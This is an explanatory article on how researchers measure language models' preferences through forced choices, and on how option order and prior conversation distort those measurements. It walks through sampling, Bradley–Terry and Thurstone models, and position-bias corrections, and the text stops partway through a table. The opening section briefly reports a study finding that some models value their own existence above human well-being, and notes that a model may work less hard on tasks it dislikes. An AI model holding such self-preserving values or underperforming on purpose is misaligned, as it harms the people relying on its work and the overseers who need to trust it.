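# Order effects and path dependence in the stated preferences of language models

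## How a language model is asked what it prefers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train such models on very large amounts of writing, then train them further to reply as helpful assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because an assistant will answer almost any question, a researcher can ask one to choose between two outcomes or two tasks, repeat this for many pairs, and treat the pattern of answers as a set of preferences. But many models change their choice when the order of the two options is reversed (an order effect, or position effect), and a choice may also depend on what came earlier in the same conversation (path dependence).

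Much research relies on choices of this kind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used them to study the values of 23 models and concluded that larger models have coherent value systems, some of which place the model's own existence above human well-being. The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how twelve models trade risk against return, because people have begun to let models make financial decisions for them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, add that a model may work less hard on tasks it would rather not do, and that preferences may be a basis for claims about the welfare of AI systems. These uses all assume that a choice carries information about the options, but if swapping the options reverses the choice, it depends at least partly on their order.

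### From the prompt to the letter

The usual instrument is the forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of the listed options, usually by a single letter. In the format that Mazeika and colleagues used, with slightly different words, a forced choice looks like this:

> Which of these two outcomes would you prefer?
>
> Option A: You receive a pet parrot.
>
> Option B: You receive a kayak.
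>
> Reply with one letter only, A or B.

The model reads this text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (For Claude, the family of models made by the company Anthropic, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.) It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If u<sub>A</sub> is the score of the token "A", the rule is

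$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u_A/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose "A" scores 2 points higher than "B" and every other token has a negligible chance. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" about 88% of the time, at temperature 0.5 about 98%, and at temperature 2 about 73%. The scores are the same in all three cases. As the temperature approaches zero the top-scoring token wins every time, at least in theory; Anthropic warns that even at zero, identical requests can produce different outputs.

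A single answer is therefore one draw, and is weak evidence of how uneven the odds were. Mazeika and colleagues sent most of their prompts ten times at temperature 1. With an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, a researcher can skip the repetition and read the scores directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. They also note that the rule above has exactly the form of a random utility model, in which each option has a score plus random noise and the option with the higher total is chosen.

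Anthropic's *migration guide* explains that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, accepts only the default temperature and can reason before its visible answer unless the user switches that feature off. In one example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a one-letter answer to a quiz question took 32 output tokens, most of them hidden reasoning. Randomness can therefore affect the choice well before the model writes the letter. The model may reach different conclusions in two calls, and after each conclusion the letter is close to certain.

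### Why a fresh conversation has no memory

A language model can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is the text it receives with the request. In a conversation of several turns, the context contains the new message and all the earlier ones, including the model's own replies, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes. Answering a question does not change the model, and by default Anthropic's interface keeps no record between requests, so the user's software has to send the whole history each time.

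A model that chose the parrot in one conversation carries no trace of that choice into the next. If it chooses the parrot again, this is because the same program processed the same text. Path dependence can arise only from text in the context. (Products that seem to remember their users do so by putting stored notes into the context.) An experimenter can therefore make a hundred fresh calls with one prompt and get a hundred separate draws, unaffected by fatigue, practice or a wish to look consistent with the first answer, which is impossible with a human subject.

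The experimenter can also write the earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic says that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not have come from Claude. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The models sometimes declined on the grounds that an AI has no preferences. Goli and Singh therefore started a new conversation for each question, with an edited reply in which the model had already agreed to act as a survey participant. The models then answered, but their choices were conditional on that reply, which was itself part of the preceding conversation.

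### What the answers might express

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective judgment that one thing is better than another. For example, a traveller prefers a window seat to an aisle seat if she rates the window seat as better.

Being indifferent between two options also means ranking them as exactly equal, so any improvement to one should decide the choice. Most people are indifferent between two ten-dollar bills, but would choose whichever one came with an extra cent.

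A preferential gap is the lack of a ranking between two options. When there is a gap, a small improvement to one option may not decide the choice. Someone torn between a week in Rome and a week in the mountains will often stay torn if the hotel in Rome includes breakfast, even though she prefers Rome with breakfast to Rome without it. In the sweetening test for such gaps, a researcher slightly improves one option and checks whether the model now chooses it.

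Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and incomplete if this fails for even one pair. A diner with complete preferences could compare any two dishes on the menu. Real diners rarely need to, because someone who knows which of five dishes she wants has no reason to rank the other four.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how someone whose preferences violate it can lose money. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and exchanges it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has paid thirty cents and has the same stamp she started with.

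Researchers do not always use these words in the same way, and "completeness" causes the most confusion. Buchanan and Foster use it for the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered, "A" or "B", rather than some other token. A model could score perfectly on that measure and still have gaps throughout its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues give the standard definition but treat decisiveness as a rough sign of completeness, so if a model often splits its answers evenly, its preferences look less complete. By their own definition, though, a model that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences.

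A forced choice produces a letter in all of these cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on how the form of a question affects measured preferences, presents models with moral dilemmas and adds two answers that a forced choice leaves out: "Equal", for actions that are equally valid or invalid, and "Depends", for cases where the model cannot decide. "Equal" is close to indifference, and "Depends" is closer to a gap in the model's preferences, although a model could also pick it just because the dilemma gives too few facts.

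### Stated choices and choices the model must carry out

The model's choice in the parrot question has no consequence, and the conversation usually ends once the model answers with a letter. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on choices where the model had to do the task it picked, which is the only kind of consequence that is easy to arrange for a language model. In one experiment, the model saw two questions from Quora, wrote its choice on the first line, and then answered that question. In another, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and then did the version it chose.

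Economists call choices with real consequences revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) uses the same term for choices in concrete but hypothetical scenarios, as opposed to answers about abstract principles. Wang and colleagues object that a model told it controls an imaginary trolley could not plausibly take the choice to be real. "Carried-out choice" is a clearer name for a choice that the model then has to act on.

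Such choices are better evidence of what a model will do at work, but they are also subject to order effects. The model still gives the letter first and produces it in the same way, and Wang and colleagues found large position effects in several of their models.

### Three things that can vary

A researcher can keep the same two options but change their order, the wording of the question, or the conversation that comes before it.

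The order of the options can strongly affect which one a model chooses. When Wang and colleagues had models choose between professional work tasks, they estimated that position alone tilted the odds for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about 257 to 1 towards whichever task came first. The direction of the bias can also vary within a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option, at odds of about 5 to 1, when choosing between Quora questions, but the first, at about 3 to 1, when choosing between work tasks. The first option is normally also labelled "A", so swapping the contents of the two slots cannot separate a bias towards the top of the list from a bias towards the letter. To separate them, the researcher has to change the labels as well.

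Changes to labels, phrasing, language or punctuation count as changes of wording if they keep the content the same. Mazeika and colleagues tested all of these on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting rankings of outcomes correlated strongly with the originals. This suggests that the broad order is stable, but it is weaker evidence about any given pair. A correlation over a long list depends mostly on outcomes that are far apart, so it can stay high even if the order of close pairs reverses.

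The rankings also barely moved when the preference questions came after long logs of software engineering work. But those logs had nothing to do with the options. A much harder test would be to include an earlier turn in which the model had already chosen between two of the options, such as a parrot and a kayak.

### What an average can hide

An invented example shows why results should be reported separately for each order of the options. A researcher asks a model to choose between a parrot and a kayak in 200 fresh conversations, half in each order. The model chooses the parrot in 90 of the 100 conversations where the parrot comes first, and in 40 of the 100 where it comes second.

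Asking in each order equally often is called counterbalancing, and here it gives an average of 65% for x, the parrot. The model doesn't show this mild preference in either order. It almost always chooses the parrot when the parrot is listed first, but chooses the kayak 60% of the time when the kayak is listed first, so the majority choice reverses. Random variation is not a plausible explanation, because the difference between the orders is 50 percentage points and its standard error with this many calls is about 6.

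Quite different models would produce the same average:

| Invented model | Chooses x when x is first | Chooses x when x is second | Average for x | Chooses the first option, whatever it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No position effect | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| The example | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Stronger pull to the first option | 100% | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Pull to the second option | 40% | 90% | 65% | 25% |

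If one call is drawn at random from each order in the example, the model picks the first option both times in 54% of such pairs, the parrot both times in 36%, the kayak both times in 6%, and the second option both times in 4%. In 58% of pairs, then, the model picks the same position but a different option. Counterbalancing is still far better than using a single order, which would have given a figure of either 90% or 40% for the parrot, but it doesn't explain the difference between those two figures.

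Results like these have five possible explanations. The model may have one ranking, with the parrot somewhat above the kayak, and answer inconsistently because of noise. It may rank the two equally and pick the first option to express indifference when the format allows no tie. It may have a real, possibly strong preference that a bias towards the first position partly hides. Its preferences may be incomplete, with no ranking between parrot and kayak, so that an earlier choice can settle a later one. Or the model may have had no preference before it was asked, and the order and wording of the question produced its answer.

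## The view that there is one ranking, seen through noise

The simplest explanation is that the model ranks the parrot above the kayak by some definite amount, and its answers vary randomly around that ranking. People's judgments of weight vary in the same way. Someone who lifts a 1 kg parcel and then a 1.1 kg parcel will sometimes call the lighter one heavier, even though she can feel weight. How often she makes this mistake shows how different the parcels feel to her, because she confuses similar weights more often than very different ones.

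By the same reasoning, a language model's inconsistency can measure how close two options are in value. If the model picks the parrot over the kayak 60% of the time, and over a broken umbrella 95% of the time, the kayak is probably closer to the parrot in value than the umbrella is. The view can also be tested, because scores fitted to some of a model's choices should predict its choices on new pairs. To a large extent, they do.

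### Two models of noisy choice

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out the mathematics in 1927, for people comparing things like weights and samples of handwriting. Suppose that each time someone considers option x, its value to her is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m<sub>x</sub> and variance v<sub>x</sub>, and that she picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean m<sub>x</sub> − m<sub>y</sub> and variance v<sub>x</sub> + v<sub>y</sub>. She picks x when the difference is above zero, so

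$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the parrot has mean 1, the kayak has mean 0 and both variances are 1, the parrot wins 76% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each option has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. If u is the natural logarithm of γ, this gives

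$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{\gamma_x}{\gamma_x+\gamma_y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}}$$

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 3 at 95%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing x over y are u<sub>x</sub> − u<sub>y</sub>, the difference between the two options' scores, so adding 5 to every option's score does not change the probabilities.

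In both models, the probabilities for some pairs determine the probabilities for others. Suppose a language model picks the parrot over the kayak 70% of the time, and the kayak over a lamp 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so 7 to 3 times 3 to 2 gives 7 to 2, and the parrot should beat the lamp 78% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal variances also gives 78%. The exact shape of the noise rarely matters much, but the assumption that every option has one score is a strong one, and it rules out cycles such as rock, paper, scissors. As Fang and colleagues point out, n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, and the Bradley–Terry model has to produce all of them from n − 1 free numbers. With 500 options, that means 124,750 probabilities from 499 numbers.

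### Why sampling fits the model exactly

In a language model, part of this is true by construction, because sampling already follows a random utility model. In the proof that Buchanan and Foster give, the software draws a token at temperature τ, and the winner is the token with the largest total:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, and each ε<sub>i</sub> is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below ε is exp(−e<sup>−ε</sup>).

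To find the probability that token i wins, fix its noise ε<sub>i</sub> for a moment. Token j loses to it if ε<sub>j</sub> is below ε<sub>i</sub> + (u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>)/τ. The draws are independent, so the chance that every other token loses is the product of these probabilities. Averaging that product over all possible values of ε<sub>i</sub>, and substituting t for e<sup>−ε<sub>i</sub></sup>, leaves a simple integral:

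$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by e<sup>u<sub>i</sub>/τ</sup> gives exactly the rule by which the software turns scores into probabilities.

This result does not show that the model has a stable preference, because the scores in the proof belong to the tokens "A" and "B" in one particular prompt, not to parrots and kayaks. A program that always scored "A" five points above "B", whatever the options were, would satisfy the theorem, and so would a network with random weights. Within a single prompt the scores are always transitive, because they are numbers. Only experiments can show whether the score of "A" when A is the parrot and the score of "B" when B is the parrot both reflect one underlying value of the parrot. Buchanan and Foster likewise treat the usual axioms of preference as restrictions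 to test, not as consequences of the architecture.

Sampling noise is independent from call to call, so it averages out over many calls. The proof therefore also shows that a model that picks the parrot 90% of the time in one order and 40% in the other has different scores in the two prompts. Noise alone cannot explain that difference, so the one-ranking view has to include some other cause.

### Adding a position term

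The usual addition is a constant for the effect of an item's position in the list. Statisticians used such constants long before language models. Fang and colleagues give the example of home advantage in sport, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, credits a term for order of presentation to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

Let d be the log-odds of choosing x over y with no pull from position, and let b be the pull towards the first option. The log-odds of choosing x are then d + b when x comes first and d − b when it comes second. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the model chooses x in the two orders, and L₁ and L₂ are their log-odds, then

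$$d = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_1-L_2}{2}$$

The parrot's rates of 90% and 40% have log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41, so d is 0.90 and b is 1.30. Without the effect of position, the model would choose the parrot 71% of the time, higher than the plain average of 65%.

The gap can be much larger. Take d = 1 and b = 3. The model chooses x about 98% of the time when x is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, but without the position pull the rate would be 73%. The reason is that percentages have a ceiling. A pull of 3 in favour of x can only raise 73% to 98%, while the same pull against x lowers it to 12%. With d fixed at 1, a stronger pull brings the average ever closer to 50%:

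| Position term b | Chooses x when x is first | Chooses x when x is second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 2% | 51% |

Averaging over the two orders still gives the correct direction of the preference, because the average stays on the correct side of 50%, but it understates the strength. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by working with log-odds, in effect using the formula for d above. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines the verdicts of several language models acting as judges. It instead adjusts each judge's probabilities for the two orders to make them consistent before fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

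A single pair can't test the position term, though, because some values of the two unknowns, d and b, will fit any two rates between 0% and 100%, however the model produced them. Testing it requires several pairs, across which the values of d should add up along one scale and b should stay roughly constant. Ten or twenty calls often produce a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which has infinite log-odds, so researchers who can't read the scores directly tend to pool many pairs and fit one b to all of them.

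### The founding study

The main evidence for one ranking comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have cost too much. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, and then asked mostly about pairs of outcomes that had close fitted means and had appeared in few comparisons. They then refitted the model and chose more pairs in the same way. Each outcome had its own mean and variance, so the fit could allow for outcomes about which a language model was especially erratic.

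The fitted scores predicted choices on pairs held back from the fitting, more accurately for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer with scale and fell below 1% of triads in the largest models. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triads, since two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cyclic.

Several findings would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only a habit of answering "A". When a model was given one outcome at a time, a linear readout of its internal activity could predict the scores, and the readout worked better in larger models. Larger models also valued a lottery at closer to the average value of its prizes. Some questions had no list of options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and on these the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

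The evidence is better for the ranking of the outcomes than for the distances between them. Mazeika and colleagues scored accuracy by which outcome won each pair, not by how often it won. Many of their pairs also compare outcomes of very different value, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, and such pairs rarely form cycles. They pooled the two presentation orders before fitting, so any strong position effect would have moved the pooled rates towards 50%. They consider this correct because they think such position effects express indifference.

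### Models that have to do the task

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models from ten providers and had the models carry out their choices. Each model saw 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and 720 pairs of tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one position term for each model and task set.

They compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models produced fewer cycles on the Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences on both the Quora questions (0.51) and the work tasks (0.55). Mazeika and colleagues had found roughly the same pattern for hypothetical outcomes, so it seems to hold whether or not the choices have consequences.

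Position effects complicate the result about cycles, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, with the order of the options randomised. If a model always takes the first option and each pair appears once in a random order, a quarter of all triads form cycles, just as if the model had answered at random. When the researchers left out models with strong position effects, the correlation on Quora questions only weakened to −0.60, with 14 models left. On the work tasks it was −0.25, with 13 models left, which could easily be chance. They consider the results for all models more representative because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a job, but the cause matters a great deal for the one-ranking view, because a position term can explain only the cycles that come from position.

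The position terms are in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The largest is 964 points, or a b of about 5.5, for Llama 3.3 70B on the work tasks. By comparison, the gap between the most and least popular categories of Quora question was typically a little over 600 points. If Llama would choose a work task 90% of the time when position had no effect, it would choose that task only about 3% of the time when it was listed second.

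| Model | Reasons before answering | Quora questions | Work tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | +483 (16 to 1) | +964 (257 to 1) |
| Mistral Large | no | −244 (4 to 1) | +716 (62 to 1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | −263 (5 to 1) | −639 (40 to 1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | −200 (3 to 1) | +344 (7 to 1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | −162 (2.5 to 1) | +34 (1.2 to 1) |
| GPT 5.4 | adaptive | −62 (1.4 to 1) | −78 (1.6 to 1) |
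| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | −64 (1.4 to 1) | +16 (1.1 to 1) |

A positive term means a pull towards the first option, and a negative one means a pull towards the second. Models that reason before they answer, either always or when they judge it useful, have terms closer to zero. Their average size was 94 points on Quora questions and 101 on work tasks, against 230 and 417 for the other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully.

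That may be right, but the reasoning models also tend to be newer and more capable, and Buchanan and Foster found evidence against it when they told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between two investment portfolios. The position term rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.30 to −1.14. The models also responded more strongly to the portfolios themselves, but not enough to offset the larger position effect. In Gemma 2, position was worth roughly 3 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and roughly 8 with it. Telling a model to explain its reasoning therefore doesn't remove the need to correct for position, though models trained to reason may behave differently.

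### Whether one position term is enough

One order term per model is not enough. In 11 of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the sign of the term differs between the Quora questions and the work tasks. Some of those estimates are too close to zero to mean much, but in six models both are more than twice their reported uncertainty from zero. Mistral Large leans towards whichever question comes second, but it leans much more strongly towards whichever task comes first. A correction measured on one set of questions could therefore increase the order effect on another.

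A separate term for each task set is better, and for some models it may be enough. Buchanan and Foster checked whether the term varied among pairs of portfolios. In Llama 3.1 70B it was about 0.56, and the largest and smallest terms among the groups of easy, medium and hard choices differed by only 0.07 on average. In Gemma 2 9B the term averaged 0.79 and the corresponding difference was 0.90, so the average describes few of the pairs. In Qwen 3 8B the term was +0.30 on pairs that the researchers had picked to measure risk attitudes efficiently, but about −0.99 on pairs drawn at random from the same range of portfolios. Ten random draws all gave values between −1.06 and −0.92, so the difference was not due to chance in sampling.

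*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports a similar variation in a language model that compares items on many features. Position affects the model's judgments more on some features than on others. The paper still keeps one shared term because its design prevents this variation from affecting the items' scores.

How much the variation in b matters depends on the design. A researcher who asks a pair in both orders, and can measure both log-odds, gets the correct d for that pair whatever its b is, as long as swapping the order doesn't change d. If she asks each pair in only one randomly chosen order, she has to subtract a shared b. When a pair's true b is 1 higher than the shared value, her estimate of d will be 1 too high in favour of whichever option came first. Random ordering spreads these errors over all the options,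 so none of them gains systematically, but the errors look just like noise in the model's preferences.

### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster provide the most detailed test of what is left after the correction. Twelve models chose between portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations (a measure of risk) of 10% to 55%. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability in every pair. The rankings were also close to transitive. When a model's first two choices in a set of three portfolios implied a third, its third choice matched at least 95% of the time in eleven models and 86% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

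Position mattered where the one-ranking view predicts it should. If a model takes whichever letter has the higher score, it will pick the same slot in both orders only when b is larger than d in absolute value. A constant pull should therefore decide only the close choices. In the seven open-weight models, position decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that the researchers had matched to be about equally attractive. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a ranking plus a position term. It also contradicts Buchanan and Foster's remark in the paper's main text that position bias appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence, because choices that trade return against risk do have consequences.

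The strength of the preferences was much less stable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds between x and y depend on x and y alone, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested it by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and in risk. This changed the odds between the original two in every language model, even after a correction for position. On the paper's index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to odds that shift by a factor of about 1.2, down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a factor of about 15. The models that scored lowest also tended to have strong position effects. So a d measured from two options may be a poor guide to the same pair in a longer list, even if its sign is right.

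The method can find a single scale of values when there is one. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a known formula for trading return against risk, and to ignore labels and order. On new pairs, the method recovered a risk aversion of 0.00456 where the target was 0.0045, and 0.000087 where it was 0.0001. The trained models treated identical portfolios almost identically, regardless of label. The model with the higher risk aversion still scored only 0.80 on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a model trained to have one scale of values can remain somewhat sensitive to an irrelevant third option.

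Ordinary models do worse when the wording changes. In Ministral 3 8B, the estimate of risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 when the researchers replaced full sentences with a compact list of the same numbers, and a third, more neutral wording also gave 0.0043. The fitted values imply that the model picks a portfolio with an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation over one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation 61% of the time under the original wording but 48% under the compact one, so the majority choice reverses. Between 89% and 99% of the triads were still consistent under each of the three wordings, which shows that a model can have a coherent ranking under each wording even when the ranking changes from one wording to another.

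## Whether always choosing the same position shows indifference or hides a preference

A position term measures the pull of a list position but leaves its cause open. Suppose a model answers "A" when the parrot comes first and "A" again when the kayak comes first. It may have no preference, and use "A" to express this because the question allows no tie. Or it may prefer the kayak, but less strongly than it leans towards the first position. A researcher who averages over the two orders records 50% in both cases. That is correct if the model is indifferent, but it erases a preference if the model would rather have the kayak. (A preferential gap would also fit these answers.)

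*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which a language model chose between texts by people and texts by models. Position decided 40% of the items in the median run, and the share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs.

### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue in Appendix G of their paper that always choosing the same position shows indifference, and they describe order effects as a learned strategy for representing it. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It takes the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, and the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000. When the sum is $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders. The model therefore responds to what the options are, and chooses by position only at the middle sum.

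The habit also looks consistent within a model. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Each model might have its own way of expressing indifference, like someone who ticks the first box on a form whenever she doesn't care.

The main evidence that always choosing the same position shows indifference comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They fitted their utility models twice, once with answers averaged over both orders of the options and once without averaging. Across a wide range of language models, averaging made the utility models much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. The researchers reason that if "always A" means a tie, averaging correctly records it as 50–50, so the fit should improve.

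### Why a better fit cannot decide

Averaging over both orders should also improve the fit if always choosing the same position is a bias. Suppose a model is indifferent between the parrot and the kayak and always answers "A". A researcher who asks in only one order will record a firm preference for whichever item she listed first. This false preference will distort the fitted scores, and averaging removes it.

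The model in the earlier example has a preference of d = 1, here for the parrot, and a pull of b = 3 towards the first option. A researcher who always lists the kayak first will wrongly record a firm preference for the kayak, whereas the average over both orders puts the parrot slightly ahead. Averaging removes an error in both cases, so the improvement in fit shows only that data from a single order contain such errors.

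A more useful test would use the pairs where the model always picks the same position. If the model is indifferent, its other choices should imply equal scores for the two options. If position is overriding a preference, those scores should often differ. Appendix G reports only the overall fit.

The car example has the same problem, because a model with a definite preference can give all six answers. Suppose a model values the car exactly as much as $3,500. Let its log-odds of choosing m dollars over the car, without any pull from position, be

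$$d = 10\,\ln\left(\frac{m}{3500}\right)$$

and let the pull towards the first option be b = 7. The model then behaves like this:

| Sum of money | Invented model takes the money when it is first | Invented model takes the money when it is second | What GPT-4o chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | the car in both orders |
| $3,000 | 99.6% | 0.02% | "A" in both orders |
| $10,000 | over 99.9% | 97% | the money in both orders |

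The invented model prefers the car to $3,000 and would choose it 82% of the time if position had no effect. It differs from a truly indifferent model in how wide a range of sums lets the first option win in both orders. A model that ranks the car and $3,000 as exactly equal should take the money at $3,001 and the car at $2,999. In the invented model, the first option wins in both orders from about $1,740 to about $7,050. The three sums in Appendix G are too far apart to show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a preference hidden by position, but varying the sum in small steps could.

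The disagreement is partly about words. Mazeika and colleagues also describe GPT-4o's answer at $3,000 as "a lack of strong opinion", which is looser than exact equality and would cover a weak preference that position overrides. But the two cases still differ, because the 50–50 label loses information only if the model has a weak preference.

In public discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun some of the experiments suggested measuring how much position is worth instead of averaging out its effect. Each outcome would be treated as two, one for each slot, and the fitted scores would show how much money or how many lives the favoured slot was worth. The critic expected it to be worth a lot. Mazeika replied that order effects are a way of representing indifference, and that people might also always pick "A" if they had no preference. The critic found this plausible, but the measurement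 would still be relevant, because a position that only breaks ties is worth nothing and any real difference between the options outweighs it. In the invented model above, moving the money from second place to first is worth as much as quadrupling the sum.

### Preferences that position overrides

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) argue that an option's position can reverse a real preference. They tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) on choices between wall colours and between résumés.

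Their method compares two temperatures. At temperature 0, where the answers hardly vary, an option's share of the choices over both orders will be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, and 50% means that the model always took the same position. At temperature 1 the answers vary, so the share can show a preference that was invisible before. Yin and colleagues use this to define three classes:

| Class | Share for option a at temperature 0 | Share for option a at temperature 1 |
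| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust preference for a | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | about 50% | above 50% |
| Indifference | about 50% | exactly 50% |

One paper illustrates a fragile preference with made-up numbers. Option a has a value of 5, option b has a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model chooses a when a comes first, because 5.2 is more than 5.1, and b when b comes first, because 5.3 is more than 5. The model looks indifferent because it always chooses the first option, even though it values b slightly more.

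Now suppose temperature 1 adds random noise to the first option, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. When a comes first, it wins if the noise is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. When b comes first, it wins if the noise is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the choices, so the model does prefer b.

In the colour study, the researchers asked which of two colours was best for a child's room. The model answered with the name of the colour, so a preference for the letter "A" could not explain any order effect. Each model saw one pair at each of four quality levels. GPT-4o-mini, for example, compared Aqua Mist with Soft Sky Blue at the top level and Onyx with Obsidian at the bottom.

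At temperature 0, the same position won at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and quality level. This figure is weak evidence of how often position decides choices in general, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently. When they compared colours from neighbouring quality levels, the better colour won more often.

They then asked about each pair 600 times at temperature 1, and in eight of the twelve combinations the model chose one colour significantly more often. The clearest results were 65% for Hot Pink over Burgundy in Llama 3 8B, and 64% for Pale Linen over Oyster and 61% for Black over Hot Pink in Claude 3 Haiku. The other five were between 54% and 56%, and three of those would not be significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. This is good evidence of hidden preferences in some pairs, but most of the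 preferences are slight.

The test can also miss preferences, because it treats all 600 answers as tosses of a single coin. At the top quality level, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever colour came first in 98 of 100 calls at temperature 1. Over the 600 calls, it chose Aqua Mist 53% of the time, which is not a significant preference under the test. But if it chose the second colour in only about 2% or 3% of all 600 calls, nearly all of those choices must have been for Aqua Mist. If the model chose the first position to express a tie, there would be no reason for its exceptions to favour one colour.

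Raising the temperature doesn't create this information, which a researcher can also read directly from an open-weight model's scores. The method also fails where the position effect is strongest. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant preference between résumés at any quality level, but at the two lowest levels it chose the second résumé 99% and 100% of the time, even at temperature 1. In this state, called saturation, a model gives nearly all probability to one answer, so repeated sampling shows no variation. Averaged over both orders, the model then has to choose each résumé close to 50% of the time, whatever it prefers.

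### A pull that changes direction

Yin and colleagues also found that models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1, from the highest quality level to the lowest.

| Model and task | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
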